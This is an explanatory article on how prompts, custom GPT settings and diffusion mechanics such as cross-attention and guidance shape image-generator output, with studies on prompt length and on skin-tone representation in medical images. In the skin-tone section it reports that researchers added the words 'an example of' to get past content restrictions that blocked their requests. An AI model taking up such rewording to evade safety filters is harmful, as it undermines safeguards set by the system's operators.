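# Steering image generators with prompts and custom GPTs

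## Image generators, prompts and custom GPTs

An image generator is a program that uses an image model to make pictures from written descriptions, and often from other pictures as well. Developers train image models on very large collections of captioned images. A trained model can make a picture to fit a description that nobody has written before. Well-known examples are Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, Google's Imagen and the models that OpenAI has built into ChatGPT. People make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

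A prompt is the text a person writes to describe the picture they want. It can be two words or two pages long. Prompt engineering is writing, testing and revising prompts to get the desired output. For most people, this means looking at a picture, finding something they dislike and rewording the prompt.

A prompt applies to one request, so someone who needs forty drawings in the same style has to type the style forty times or save it somewhere. One place to save it is a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a person has set up for a particular purpose without writing code. OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* says the parts of a custom GPT include written instructions, reference files and a choice of tools, including image generation. Together these saved settings make up the configuration. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* explains that the instructions apply to every conversation, so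 a builder who wants line art can ask for it once. This is intended to prevent style drift, an unwanted change of visual style across images that should match.

### One request, from message to picture

Suppose a biology teacher has built a custom GPT for worksheets, with instructions to use thin black lines, no shading, no lettering and a white background. The teacher opens it and types "a plain leaf outline on white".

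Those six words go first to a language model, the part of ChatGPT that handles text, along with the saved instructions and anything already in the conversation. If the builder has switched on image generation, the language model can then write an image prompt, which is the text the image model receives, such as "single maple leaf, thin black outline, no shading, no text, pure white background". Nearly all of that comes from the teacher's message or instructions, but the language model added "maple", and a teacher who had an oak in mind may not find out until the picture arrives. This step, in which a language model changes or expands the user's prompt, is called prompt rewriting.

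The image model turns the image prompt into a picture, and ChatGPT displays it. If the teacher writes another message instead of keeping the picture, the chain runs again with the first leaf as part of the conversation.

Software developers can also use OpenAI's image models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A developer's program can send a prompt to the image model without going through a custom GPT, although OpenAI's system also rewrote prompts sent this way to DALL-E 3, an earlier image model. Researchers tend to favor the API because they can automate it, while ordinary users mostly work in the ChatGPT app. A result from one route may not hold on the other, because a custom GPT adds instructions and a second model that a study using the API may not have tested.

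### Why the same request gives a different leaf

If the teacher sends the same message twice, two different leaves come back. One reason is that the words leave most of the picture open. "A plain leaf outline on white" could describe an oak leaf or a willow leaf, upright or tilted, with or without veins, filling the frame or small in the middle. The image model picks these details partly at random.

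The source of randomness in an image depends on the type of model. DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which start from random noise, like the static on an untuned television, and remove a little of it at each of many steps, guided by the text. Different starting noise leads to a different leaf. The image generation that OpenAI built into its GPT-4o model in 2025 was autoregressive, meaning that the model produced an image as a sequence of pieces and drew each piece from a probability distribution that depended on the text and the earlier pieces. If an early piece starts the stem further to the left, that affects every later piece.

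Some systems let the user fix the starting noise with a number called the seed. In Stable Diffusion, using the same seed, prompt and settings produces much the same picture. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, which covers the company's newest image models, lists no seed in its table of request settings.

Inside a custom GPT the dice roll twice, because language models also choose their words by random sampling. One day's image prompt may contain "maple" and the next day's "simple oval leaf". Write *m* for the message together with the saved instructions, *t* for the image prompt and *x* for the picture. Then, if the image model receives nothing except the image prompt,

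p(*x* | *m*) = Σₜ p(*t* | *m*) · p(*x* | *t*)

where the sum runs over every image prompt the language model might write. The first factor is the spread in the rewriting, and the second is the spread in the drawing. A teacher who names the species narrows the first. It does little about the second, because a very exact image prompt still leaves the image model some room.

A single picture is therefore weak evidence about whether an instruction works. For example, OpenAI's guide describes a complexity setting that controls how much the model plans before rendering. It illustrates the setting with three paper-cut pictures of a football team celebrating in a stadium. The trophy carries a crown at low complexity and a laurel wreath at medium, and at high the big sign has moved from the foreground into the stands. But OpenAI made only one picture at each level, so we can't tell whether the crown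 came from the setting or from chance.

The same guide has better advice for people moving an existing workflow to a new model, which is to repeat each request and compare how often the output meets the criteria. That frequency is close to what researchers call controllability, or how reliably changes in the instructions produce the intended changes in the picture. Ten repeats can be too few. A system that spoils one background in five would still produce ten leaves in a row on a clean white background about 11 percent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power).

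### Where a person can step in

The obvious place to steer the image is the message, where the teacher can name the oak, rule out veins and say how much of the page the leaf should fill. The next is the GPT's saved instructions, which a builder can try on real prompts in a preview pane before sharing the GPT. According to OpenAI's help page, custom GPTs do not use saved memory, a user's personal custom instructions or earlier conversations, so each chat starts fresh. This helps make results repeatable, but it also means that last week's leaf has no effect on today's unless the teacher uploads it.

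Uploading it would make it a reference image, a picture given to the image model to show a style, subject or layout. OpenAI advises users to number these pictures and state what each is for, because a drawing of a leaf could be meant to show line quality or shape. On a phone, the teacher can also sketch the leaf inside ChatGPT and ask for a finished version.

Developers using the API can control size, output format and background through settings as well as prompts. A leaf outline suits the SVG format, which stores a drawing as editable paths instead of a grid of pixels. The background can be set to automatic, opaque or transparent. White is not an option, so a developer who needs exact white might do best to request a transparent background and place the leaf over white in ordinary software. Even then, OpenAI recommends inspecting the file, since an image model can draw the gray checkerboard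 that editing programs use to show transparency instead of making the background transparent.

Users can also ask for edits after a picture is generated. OpenAI advises requesting one change at a time and listing what must stay the same. With GPT-Image-2.6, a developer can send a transparent overlay with a circle drawn around the part to change. Even with these methods, an edit can change other parts of the image, so when some part must remain identical down to the pixel, OpenAI tells users to paste the approved edit back into the original.

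A teacher using a custom GPT cannot type directly into the image prompt. They can ask the language model to pass their words along unchanged, but the model may not follow that instruction.

### The models behind the evidence

Each generation of OpenAI's products changed the steps between a user's request and the image, so a study's date is a good guide to what it tested. DALL-E 2, released in April 2022, received people's words largely as typed. When OpenAI put DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT in October 2023, a language model began writing the image prompts. Custom GPTs added standing instructions in November 2023. In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the model that already handled text in ChatGPT, so the system could work from the whole conversation, including pictures, as well as from a written description.

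The 2026 changes were mostly to how users steer image generators. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September with templates, sketching, comments on finished images and a way to share an image's prompt, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. Images 2.6 followed on 4 November. Developers can choose between two versions of its model, the smaller and faster GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst, which is meant for detailed work and precise edits.

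OpenAI has meanwhile been closing the older models. The API dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's running list of shutdowns.

| Model or product | Introduced | OpenAI's withdrawal date |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | 12 May 2026 (API) |
| DALL-E 3 | October 2023, in ChatGPT | 12 May 2026 (API) |
| Custom GPTs | November 2023 | 11 December 2026, with exceptions |
| DALL-E GPT | November 2023 | 30 August 2026 |
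| GPT-4o image generation | March 2025 | 23 October 2026 (API version, gpt-image-1) |
| gpt-image-1.5 | December 2025 | 1 December 2026 (API) |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | 8 September 2026 | – |
| GPT-Image-2.6 | 4 November 2026 | – |

Two lesser API models, gpt-image-1-mini and chatgpt-image-latest, had the same 1 December date. OpenAI recommended gpt-image-2 as the replacement for all the models in the October and December rounds.

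Because of these dates, a researcher who doubts a published result on DALL-E 3 can no longer send the same prompts to the same model through OpenAI's API. Studies of Stable Diffusion are easier to check, because its developers released the model for download and anyone who kept a copy can run it again. The language model in the chain changes too. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and when it retires a model, it switches custom GPTs to a similar current one. A teacher's worksheet GPT can therefore start producing different leaves even though the teacher has not edited it.

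### The end of custom GPTs

The DALL-E GPT in the table was a custom GPT that OpenAI made for creating images, and it is easy to confuse with the DALL-E 3 model. OpenAI kept it available after ordinary ChatGPT had moved to newer image models. Its retirement did not affect other people's custom GPTs or their ability to generate images, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*.

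Less than two weeks later, on 11 September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* that it planned to retire custom GPTs altogether and move their builders to plugins, which combine reusable instructions with files and connected apps. Affected Enterprise customers lost the ability to create new GPTs on 26 October. People with personal accounts, paid or free, can no longer create them either. Existing GPTs keep working until the retirement date, though each becomes read-only once its owner has migrated it.

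OpenAI's help page gives that date as 11 December 2026. The exceptions are workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security approval scheme for cloud services, and Enterprise workspaces with a deferral approved by OpenAI. At the start of November, the help page gave 11 February 2027 for these workspaces, but the date seems to have moved since. *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a Comms With AI guide for communications teams that was rechecked against OpenAI's pages on 4 December, gives 28 February 2027. OpenAI also tells customers to follow the notice for their own account, which may give a different timeline.

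According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, the Enterprise transition covers public GPTs built in affected Enterprise workspaces, even for people who use them from personal accounts. Access to the old GPT doesn't guarantee access to the plugin that replaces it. Comms With AI advises builders to copy their instructions and files before 11 December, while they can still open them.

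## How the words of a prompt shape the image

A diffusion model works on numbers, so Stable Diffusion and similar models use a component called the text encoder to convert the image prompt into numbers. Researchers who run these models usually send their text straight to the encoder, so in most of their studies the prompt and the image prompt are the same.

### From words to vectors

The encoder first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a learned table to get a vector, a long list of numbers (*A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2024). Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* that T5, a language model that several image generators use as an encoder, splits about 32 percent of the words in a standard set of photo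 captions into more than one token. "Cube" can become "cu" and "be".

The encoder's layers then adjust each vector according to the words around it. "Leaf" should end up with one vector in "oak leaf" and a different one in "gold leaf on a picture frame". How well this works depends partly on the encoder's training data. CLIP, the encoder in the first versions of Stable Diffusion, was trained on 400 million images paired with text, while T5 was trained on text alone.

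### From vectors to a picture

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to captioned images and teaching the network to predict that noise. The program makes a new picture in steps, often a few dozen. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current picture, and the program removes some of it.

The prompt enters every one of these predictions through cross-attention, which *LLM-grounded Diffusion* (2023) sets out for Stable Diffusion. For each small region *i* of the picture, the network computes a query vector *q*ᵢ. For each token *j* of the prompt, it computes a key vector *k*ⱼ and a value vector. The weight that region *i* gives to token *j* is, leaving out a scaling constant,

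*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. The region then receives a mixture of the value vectors in those proportions. Suppose the prompt had only two tokens, and a region where a stem is forming scores 2 against "stem" and 0 against "white". The weights come out at 0.88 and 0.12, so "stem" dominates there. Another region may weight the same two words the other way round.

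### Guidance

Cross-attention alone tends to leave the picture only loosely tied to the prompt. Most diffusion models therefore exaggerate the prompt's influence with a method that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, developers withhold the caption from a random share of the images, such as 10 percent, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. When the network makes a picture, it does both at every step, and the program combines the two predictions:

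*e* = *e*₀ + *w*(*e*₁ − *e*₀)

Here *e*₀ is the noise predicted without the prompt, *e*₁ is the noise predicted with it, *w* is the guidance weight, and *e* is the prediction the program uses.

If one pixel has *e*₀ = 0.30 and *e*₁ = 0.34, the prompt has shifted the prediction by 0.04. At *w* = 7.5, the default in Stable Diffusion, the program uses 0.30 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.60. At *w* = 1 the formula returns 0.34, the prediction with the prompt, and guidance is off. At *w* = 0 it returns 0.30, and the prompt has no effect. If both predictions for another pixel are 0.10, every value of *w* gives 0.10, because guidance changes only pixels where the two predictions differ.

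The result, 0.60, lies well beyond both of the network's predictions. Overshooting in this way strengthens the prompt's effect, but it can also spoil the image. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), who described Google's Imagen in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, found that a higher weight improved the match to the text but eventually produced garish, unnatural pictures. Pixel values should stay between −1 and 1, and high weights pushed them outside that range. Each step starts from the previous step's output, so the error builds up. They brought the values back into range by rescaling them at every step, which let them use higher weights.

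Stronger guidance also reduces variety. Ho and Salimans trained models on photographs with category labels, such as "malamute", and made 50,000 pictures at each of a range of weights. Their paper counts guidance from zero, so its weights are one lower than the *w* used here. For 64-by-64-pixel pictures, raising *w* from 1 to 5 increased the Inception score, which rewards pictures that a classifier can recognize with confidence, from 54 to 260. But the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a whole set of pictures, including its range, is from real photographs, worsened from 1.8 to 26. It was best, at 1.55, with a little guidance (*w* = 1.1).

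The same loss occurs with text prompts. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, raising the guidance weight *w* from 3.5 to 7.5 typically collapses diversity, according to *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026). A higher weight therefore tends to make pictures follow the prompt more closely but look more alike, and too high a weight distorts the colors. Stable Diffusion users can set this weight themselves, but OpenAI lists no guidance weight among the request settings for GPT-Image-2.6, so its users have to rely more on wording.

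### Why newer models cope better with sentences

CLIP accepts only 77 tokens, around 50 words of ordinary English, and standard versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 cut off the rest. This fixed window is one reason diffusion models struggle with long paragraphs, according to *Long-Text-to-Image Generation via Compositional Prompt Decomposition* (2026). CLIP is also largely insensitive to word order, so a list of keywords loses little, but a sentence about which box sits on top of another can lose its meaning.

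A language model trained on ordinary prose can accept longer text and keep track of such relationships. Saharia and colleagues compared CLIP with T5-XXL, a much larger language model, as the encoder for Imagen. The two did about equally well on simple captions, but on DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts, human raters preferred the T5 pictures for both realism and match to the text. Enlarging the text encoder also helped more than enlarging the image model. *Lens* (2026) uses GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as the encoder and reports that stronger encoders improved prompt following in a small test model. Stronger encoders also let the model accept prompts in other languages after training only on English captions.

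Spingarn and colleagues found that, in newer image generators, much of the work of interpreting a sentence happens outside the encoder. They replaced each word's vector with an average of its vectors from unrelated sentences where it held the same position. The averaged vectors kept each word's meaning and position but carried no information about the rest of the prompt. The researchers fed them to Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein, and an AI judge compared the pictures with ones made from the normal vectors. In most settings, the pictures from averaged vectors were as good or better at least 65 percent of the time. Those from normal vectors were as good or better 70 to 90 percent of the time, so the gap was modest. The averaged vectors even produced the correct arrangement for "a white box on a black box", with the white box on top.

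In older models, the stripped-down vectors matched the normal ones in only 0.2 percent of comparisons for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4 percent for Stable Diffusion XL. Both models use a U-Net, an older network design, while the three newer models use transformers, the design behind language models. Imagen also uses a U-Net, which may explain why its encoder mattered so much.

Context still matters in the newer models when the prompt is long or asks for lettering. On a benchmark of long, detailed prompts, the stripped-down vectors held up in only 42 to 57 percent of comparisons. On prompts that ask for lettering, they held up in 24 to 37 percent. Spingarn and colleagues attribute the lettering failures to quotation marks, which change the vector of the word inside them.

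GPT-4o's image generation dropped the handoff between two separate systems, so each part of the picture could depend on every word of the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), image generation can also use everything the model has learned. For example, a teacher could ask for "the leaf on the Canadian flag" without writing "maple". It is unclear how far this account fits later models, because OpenAI declined to say whether ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses diffusion, autoregression or a mixture, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026).

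### The parts of a prompt

The model has to fill in anything the prompt leaves open. Most of what a person might want to specify falls under six headings: subject, medium, composition, light, materials and exclusions. Suppose the biology teacher now wants a poster and starts with "a frog".

| Part | Words the teacher adds | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A green tree frog climbing a reed, front feet gripping the stem | Kind of frog, setting and action |
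| Medium | Watercolor with fine ink outlines | Whether it looks painted, drawn or photographed |
| Composition | Side view, whole body visible, frog in the left third of a wide picture, right side empty | Viewpoint, scale and room for a title |
| Light | Soft daylight from the upper left | Mood, contrast and direction of shadows |
| Materials | Moist, smooth skin against a dry, ridged reed | Surface texture |
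| Exclusions | No lettering, no other animals, no border | Common extras the teacher would have to remove |

Written out, the prompt is:

> A green tree frog climbs a reed, its front feet gripping the stem. The picture is a watercolor with fine ink outlines. It is wide and shows the frog from the side, with the whole frog in the left third and the right side empty. Soft daylight comes from the upper left. The frog's skin is moist and smooth against the dry, ridged reed. There is no lettering, no other animals, and no border.

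The composition line is probably the most important for the poster, since a frog in the middle would leave no room for the title. The light line matters least, and a teacher who doesn't mind how the lighting turns out could drop it. A reference image or a saved style template could replace some of the wording about medium, and many diffusion tools have a separate negative prompt for things to exclude.

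OpenAI's guide contains a photographic prompt that has all six parts. Its subject is an elderly sailor adjusting a net on a small fishing boat, with a dog nearby. The medium is a 35mm film photograph, and the composition is a medium close-up at eye level. The light is soft and coastal, and the materials include skin with visible pores and worn surfaces. The prompt ends by ruling out glamor and heavy retouching. It also asks for a 50mm lens, but OpenAI advises treating camera specifications as cues to the image's general look, because the model may not simulate the optics exactly.

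### From keyword lists to plain description

Prompts looked different in 2022, when people using Stable Diffusion and similar models often wrote a short subject followed by a string of keywords, known as modifiers, such as "castle, highly detailed, 8k, trending on ArtStation". ArtStation is a site where professional artists show their work. Such phrases probably helped because they appeared near polished pictures in the web data used to train the models. "8k" could not have set the actual resolution, since the first versions of Stable Diffusion typically produced images 512 pixels wide. Users copied lists that seemed to work, and it was hard to tell which words had any effect.

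OpenAI says that short prompts, paragraphs, tags, instructions and JSON-like structures (text in labeled fields) can all express the same intent to GPT-Image-2.6, and it recommends whichever format is easiest to read and update. It also recommends describing visible details such as materials, colors, lighting and medium, and including "photorealistic" or "real photograph" in the prompt to get a photograph. For cinematic, rainy or neon scenes, it suggests specifying scale, atmosphere and color instead of relying on mood words alone. For people, it suggests concrete phrases such as "full body visible, feet included". A complex request can have labeled sections for scene, subject, details and constraints. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* gives the same advice for the earlier model.

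The guides give this advice without figures. The closest measurements come from *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (Chen, Deng and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026), which tested five open-weight models, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.1 Dev, on prose prompts of increasing length. An AI judge compared each model's pictures with those the same model made from its shortest prompts. All five models did worse with the longest prompts than with the shortest.

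Chen and colleagues then wrote prompts as labeled fields, each adding new information such as the position of each object, the scene or the depth. They trained a separate version of an image model called BAGEL for each level of detail. BAGEL's score on a benchmark of combined requirements rose from 46.8 to 57.7 as the average prompt grew from 447 to 1,374 tokens. So extra words helped when they added facts about the picture, which supports OpenAI's emphasis on visible detail. The experiment is weaker evidence about format, because the fields added content as well as order and the models had been trained on them. Typing JSON into a model without that training probably won't bring the same gain.

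### What longer prompts do

The most thorough study of prompt length is Zhang, Courville and colleagues' *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency* (2025, revised February 2026). They tested four versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5, XL, 3.5 Medium and 3.5 Large), the fast diffusion model FLUX.1 Schnell, and the autoregressive model Infinity, but no OpenAI models.

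The test of short prompts used a million web images, which a language model captioned at four levels of detail, with median lengths of one, two, five and eight words. It used 5,000 captions from each level and 20 generated pictures per caption. A second test made the subject more specific without adding detail, moving from "working dog" to "sled dog" to "siberian husky". The test of long prompts used detailed descriptions of photographs, adding one sentence at a time, up to 100 words. Prompts for the older models stopped at 50 words because of the 77-token limit.

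They scored the pictures on three measures:

- Quality was an automatic rating of how attractive each picture looked.
- Diversity was the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct pictures in a set.
- Consistency was the share of the prompt's details that appeared in the picture. A language model broke the prompt into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the dog white?", and a second model answered them by examining the picture.

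Diversity fell as prompts gained detail, then leveled off at around 30 words for most of the Stable Diffusion models. The plateau suggests the models were no longer following all the added details. Quality changed little between one and eight words. Over a longer range of prompt lengths, it rose at first and then slowly declined. Consistency fell throughout. Infinity matched its prompts best but varied least, with its 20 pictures amounting to only about two different ones.

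People broadly agreed with the automatic scores. Nine annotators compared sets of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and judged the one-word sets more diverse than the eight-word sets 79 percent of the time. They judged the five-word sets more diverse than the eight-word sets only 53 percent of the time, close to chance. Ten other annotators answered the yes-or-no questions for 500 pictures. The consistency score from their answers fell from 0.92 for prompts of about 10 words to 0.81 for prompts of about 50.

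Despite that last result, a longer prompt can still be the better choice, because consistency is a percentage and a longer prompt includes more details. At those rates, an image made from a short prompt with 4 checkable details would get about 3.7 of them right, and one made from a long prompt with 15 would get about 12. But if errors are independent, the chance that every detail is right drops from 72 percent to 4 percent. A teacher who wants a rich scene gains from the longer prompt, while one who needs all 15 details correct will probably have to make several pictures or fix some parts afterward. Someone making a matching set may even welcome the loss of variety.

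### Ambiguous wording

Very short prompts also cause problems, because they fit many different pictures. Zhang and colleagues note that a model given "a dog" can fall back on one typical image, such as a golden retriever. To show why, they used a toy model whose "pictures" were points on a plane in four clusters, standing for black dogs, white dogs, black cats and white cats. They trained one version only on specific labels such as "white cat", then asked it for "cat". With guidance off, its points matched the two cat clusters fairly well. With guidance at *w* = 3, they bunched together in a region with almost no training data, and the mismatch score rose from 1.2 to 23.8.

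A version trained on "black", "white", "cat" and "dog" had no such trouble with "black dog". It can add the pull of each word:

*e* = *e*₀ + (*e*_black − *e*₀) + (*e*_dog − *e*₀)

This has the same form as the guidance formula. "Cat" is harder because it means "black cat or white cat". Combining those two requires the likelihood of the current point under each, which a diffusion model does not learn. Real image models train on captions of many lengths and are far more complicated, so the toy result is only suggestive. It does fit the real models' quality scores, which dropped more steeply toward very short prompts than toward long ones.

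A prompt can also be ambiguous because a word has two meanings. "A crane by the river" could be a bird or a building machine, and only the surrounding words can show which. The averaged vectors in Spingarn and colleagues' experiment would blend the two meanings of "crane". The newer models still produced good pictures from such vectors much of the time, so they can probably often infer the meaning from the other words. But the benchmarks sorted prompts by skills such as counting and color, so the results don't show how often a double meaning leads to the wrong picture. It is safest to name a visible feature that only one of the meanings has, as in "a gray crane wading on long legs".

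Some developers leave this job to software. *Lens* places a separate language module, the Reasoner, in front of the image model to turn ambiguous requests into detailed prompts. But such a module has to settle on one reading. If it takes "crane" to mean the machine when the user wanted the bird, the image model will receive a detailed prompt for the wrong thing.

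## What a custom GPT configuration changes

A person who builds a custom GPT can settle some ambiguities before anyone types a request. If the builder writes in the instructions that every picture is for a book about wetland birds, the language model will probably take "crane" to mean the bird. ChatGPT adds the saved text to the context, which is everything the language model works from when it writes a reply, including the user's message and the conversation so far. Saving a configuration does not train the language model or the image model, so it leaves their weights, the billions of numbers that determine their output, unchanged.

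According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ordinary chats and custom GPTs on 11 March 2026. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April. The GPTs that had relied on these models moved to newer ones and kept their instructions and files, because these are not part of a model's weights.

In the earlier formula for a request, the saved instructions are part of *m*, so they affect the choice of image prompt, p(*t* | *m*), but not the drawing, p(*x* | *t*). If an image model can't reliably draw seven leaflets on a stem, saving "always draw seven leaflets" won't give it that ability. At most, the instructions can get the language model to specify seven leaflets in every image prompt.

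### What each part does when someone asks for a picture

| Part | What the builder saves | What it can do for a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description and conversation starters | A title, a summary and example prompts | Very little, although a user may send a starter as the message |
| Instructions | Rules for every conversation | Shape the image prompt and the questions that come before it |
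| Knowledge | Up to 20 files of up to 512 MB each | Supply facts and wording for the image prompt |
| Recommended model | A suggested language model | Influence which model writes the image prompt |
| Capabilities | Switches for image generation, web search, code and a writing canvas | Let the GPT make pictures, or look something up or calculate first |
| Apps or actions | Connections to outside services | Bring in material such as a product list |

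The instructions affect a custom GPT's behavior the most. OpenAI advises builders to write multi-step rules in the form "When X happens, do Y" and to prefer concrete instructions over long lists of prohibitions. The biology teacher could write "When the user names a plant but not a species, ask which species before drawing." If a GPT ignores its instructions, OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs* recommends shortening them and removing rules that conflict. For example, the language model can't satisfy both "Fill the page with the leaf" and "leave wide margins for labels," though each sounds reasonable alone.

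Instructions can also organize the conversation that leads to a picture. In *The externalization of internal experiences in psychotherapy through generative artificial intelligence* (2025), Haber, Hadar Shoval and colleagues describe VIVI, a custom GPT they built on GPT-4 and DALL-E 3. Its instructions had it interview a patient about an inner experience, make a picture of that experience and ask what to change. They tried it with one volunteer, who described his inner critic as an elderly, cynical man who smokes. He said the resulting picture was close.

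Meir then wanted a picture of a kinder voice, a smiling and empathetic woman in her sixties. He told VIVI to summarize his description and wait for his approval before drawing. VIVI did so, but he found the picture "really far" from what he had imagined. The mismatch probably arose after he approved the summary, when the language model wrote the image prompt or when DALL-E 3 drew the picture, though Meir may also have imagined things he never mentioned. We can't know from one case how often this happens.

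ChatGPT applies a custom GPT's instructions to every conversation, but it typically searches long knowledge files for relevant passages instead of loading all the text. A rule about line width on page 40 of a style guide may therefore be missing from the context when the language model writes the image prompt. OpenAI tells builders to keep rules in the instructions and use files for reference material. A list of petal counts for fifty wildflowers would be a good knowledge file for the teacher's GPT, since the language model needs only one entry at a time.

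The user also affects what reaches the language model. According to OpenAI, a user on the web can type @ in an ordinary conversation to bring in a GPT, which then works with everything already in that conversation. If the teacher has just been discussing watercolor frogs there, the next leaf may look less like the others than it would in a fresh chat.

### Whether example pictures reach the image model

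Knowledge files can be pictures, so the teacher might save a favorite leaf drawing in the GPT and expect new drawings to match it. The match depends on whether the image model receives the drawing itself or only a description of it.

Haber and colleagues describe DALL-E 3 as a model that makes images from textual prompts. The language model could look at an uploaded drawing, but it could only pass on a description in words. An image prompt can easily include "thin, slightly uneven black outline with five lobes" but not the exact path of every vein, so DALL-E 3 could make a similar leaf without being able to copy the original.

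When OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o in March 2025, the model became able to work directly from pictures uploaded in the chat. If a reference image *r* reaches the model, the second factor in the formula becomes p(*x* | *t*, *r*), so the output no longer depends on words alone. The output may still not match the reference closely. According to gen-ai.news' *I Turned Jordan Drake Into a Knight Using ChatGPT’s New Image Model* (2026), earlier versions of ChatGPT's image model often drifted from the face in a reference photo, and OpenAI aimed its September 2026 update at that problem. Images 2.6 also works from users' photos, and the reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.6 update can bring your photos to life* used it to turn a cat into an animated GIF.

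It is less clear what happens to pictures saved in the configuration. OpenAI still describes the image tool in custom GPTs as creating images from text prompts. Its troubleshooting advice warns that ChatGPT may not interpret images in files reliably and asks builders to add text describing any important visuals. That advice is mostly about answering questions from documents, so it doesn't show whether the image model can receive a saved drawing as a picture.

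A builder can test whether the image model receives images saved in the knowledge files by using a drawing that is hard to describe, such as a leaf with an irregular pattern of insect holes. The builder would make several pictures with the drawing in the knowledge files and several with it uploaded in the chat. If the pattern reappears only after the chat upload, the image model probably isn't getting the saved copy. Without such a test, it's safer to describe the style in the instructions and ask users to upload the reference image each time.

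### Using code to vary the picture

Instructions can tell the language model to use another tool before it writes the image prompt. O'Malley, Veenhuizen and Ahmed (2024), in *Ensuring Appropriate Representation in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Medical Imagery*, used this to change the range of skin tones in medical pictures. Medical textbooks underrepresent dark skin, and they wanted to know whether image generators did too and whether a custom GPT could correct it.

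The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Midjourney for 100 images each of psoriasis, a skin disease, using the prompt "a photograph of an example of psoriasis". The words "an example of" helped them get past content restrictions that sometimes blocked the request. Another 100 images came from a custom GPT, which they call a custom model although it used the same DALL-E 3 image model.

The GPT's instructions had the language model run Python code to draw a random number from 1 to 100, look up the skin tone for that number in a table, and include it in the image prompt as the top priority. For example, numbers 61 to 72 stood for "medium", or 4 on a scale from 1 (white) to 10 (black), and 93 to 97 stood for "brown", or 8. The researchers set the ranges to match the 2012 American National Election Studies survey, which had skin tone scores for 1,994 people.

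The code matters because a language model told only to vary the skin tone would have to pick each tone itself, and nothing would keep its picks in proportion to the population. The study included no images made with that instruction alone, so it can't show how much the random draw added.

Three researchers scored each picture on a standard ten-point skin color scale, and the median of their scores counted. They left out four DALL-E 3 pictures and one Midjourney picture that showed no skin. Grouping their scores gives these shares:

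| Skin tone score | US survey | Lookup table | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney | Custom GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (lightest) | 60% | 60% | 96% | 100% | 78% |
| 4 to 5 | 19% | 19% | 3% | 0% | 11% |
| 6 to 10 (darkest) | 21% | 21% | 1% | 0% | 11% |

The configuration changed the pictures. Only one of the 195 usable images from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney scored 6 or higher, compared with 11 of the 100 from the custom GPT.

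O'Malley and colleagues compared each set with the survey using a chi-square goodness-of-fit test. For each of the ten scores, the test takes the difference between the observed and expected numbers of pictures, squares it and divides by the expected number. The survey implies that 22 of every 100 pictures should score 1, and the custom GPT produced 31, which contributes (31 − 22)² / 22, or about 3.7. The statistic is the sum of the ten contributions, and a larger value means a worse fit. It was 66.2 for DALL-E 3, 120.4 for Midjourney and 17.4 for the custom GPT.

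### Did the custom GPT match the population?

The researchers concluded that the custom GPT's pictures closely matched the US population because the difference in skin tones was not statistically significant. The p value was .04, above the .01 threshold they had set. If the GPT really did produce skin tones in the survey's proportions, a mismatch at least this large would turn up by chance about 4 percent of the time.

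The researchers hoped to find no difference, so setting a low significance threshold made their conclusion easier to reach. A low threshold usually makes a study more cautious because it makes a difference harder to claim. The custom GPT would have failed the test at the more common threshold of .05, which the researchers used to calculate how many images they needed. Even a result above the threshold doesn't establish a match. With 100 images, the study could reliably detect only large differences, as they acknowledge.

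The p value is also less exact than it looks, because the survey implies only one or two pictures at each of the two darkest scores, and the chi-square test is unreliable with such small numbers. Merging the three darkest scores into one group raises the p value to about .055, slightly above the usual threshold. The overall result is therefore borderline, and whether it counts as significant can depend on the threshold or grouping.

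The lookup table assigns the numbers 80 to 100 to tones 6 to 10, so about 21 percent of the draws should have requested one of those darker tones. Raters scored only 11 percent of the pictures in that range. If the true rate were 21 percent, a set of 100 pictures would contain 11 or fewer darker ones less than 1 percent of the time. If the code requested darker tones about as often as expected, and no request for a lighter tone produced a darker picture, then roughly half the requests for darker skin produced pictures that raters scored as lighter.

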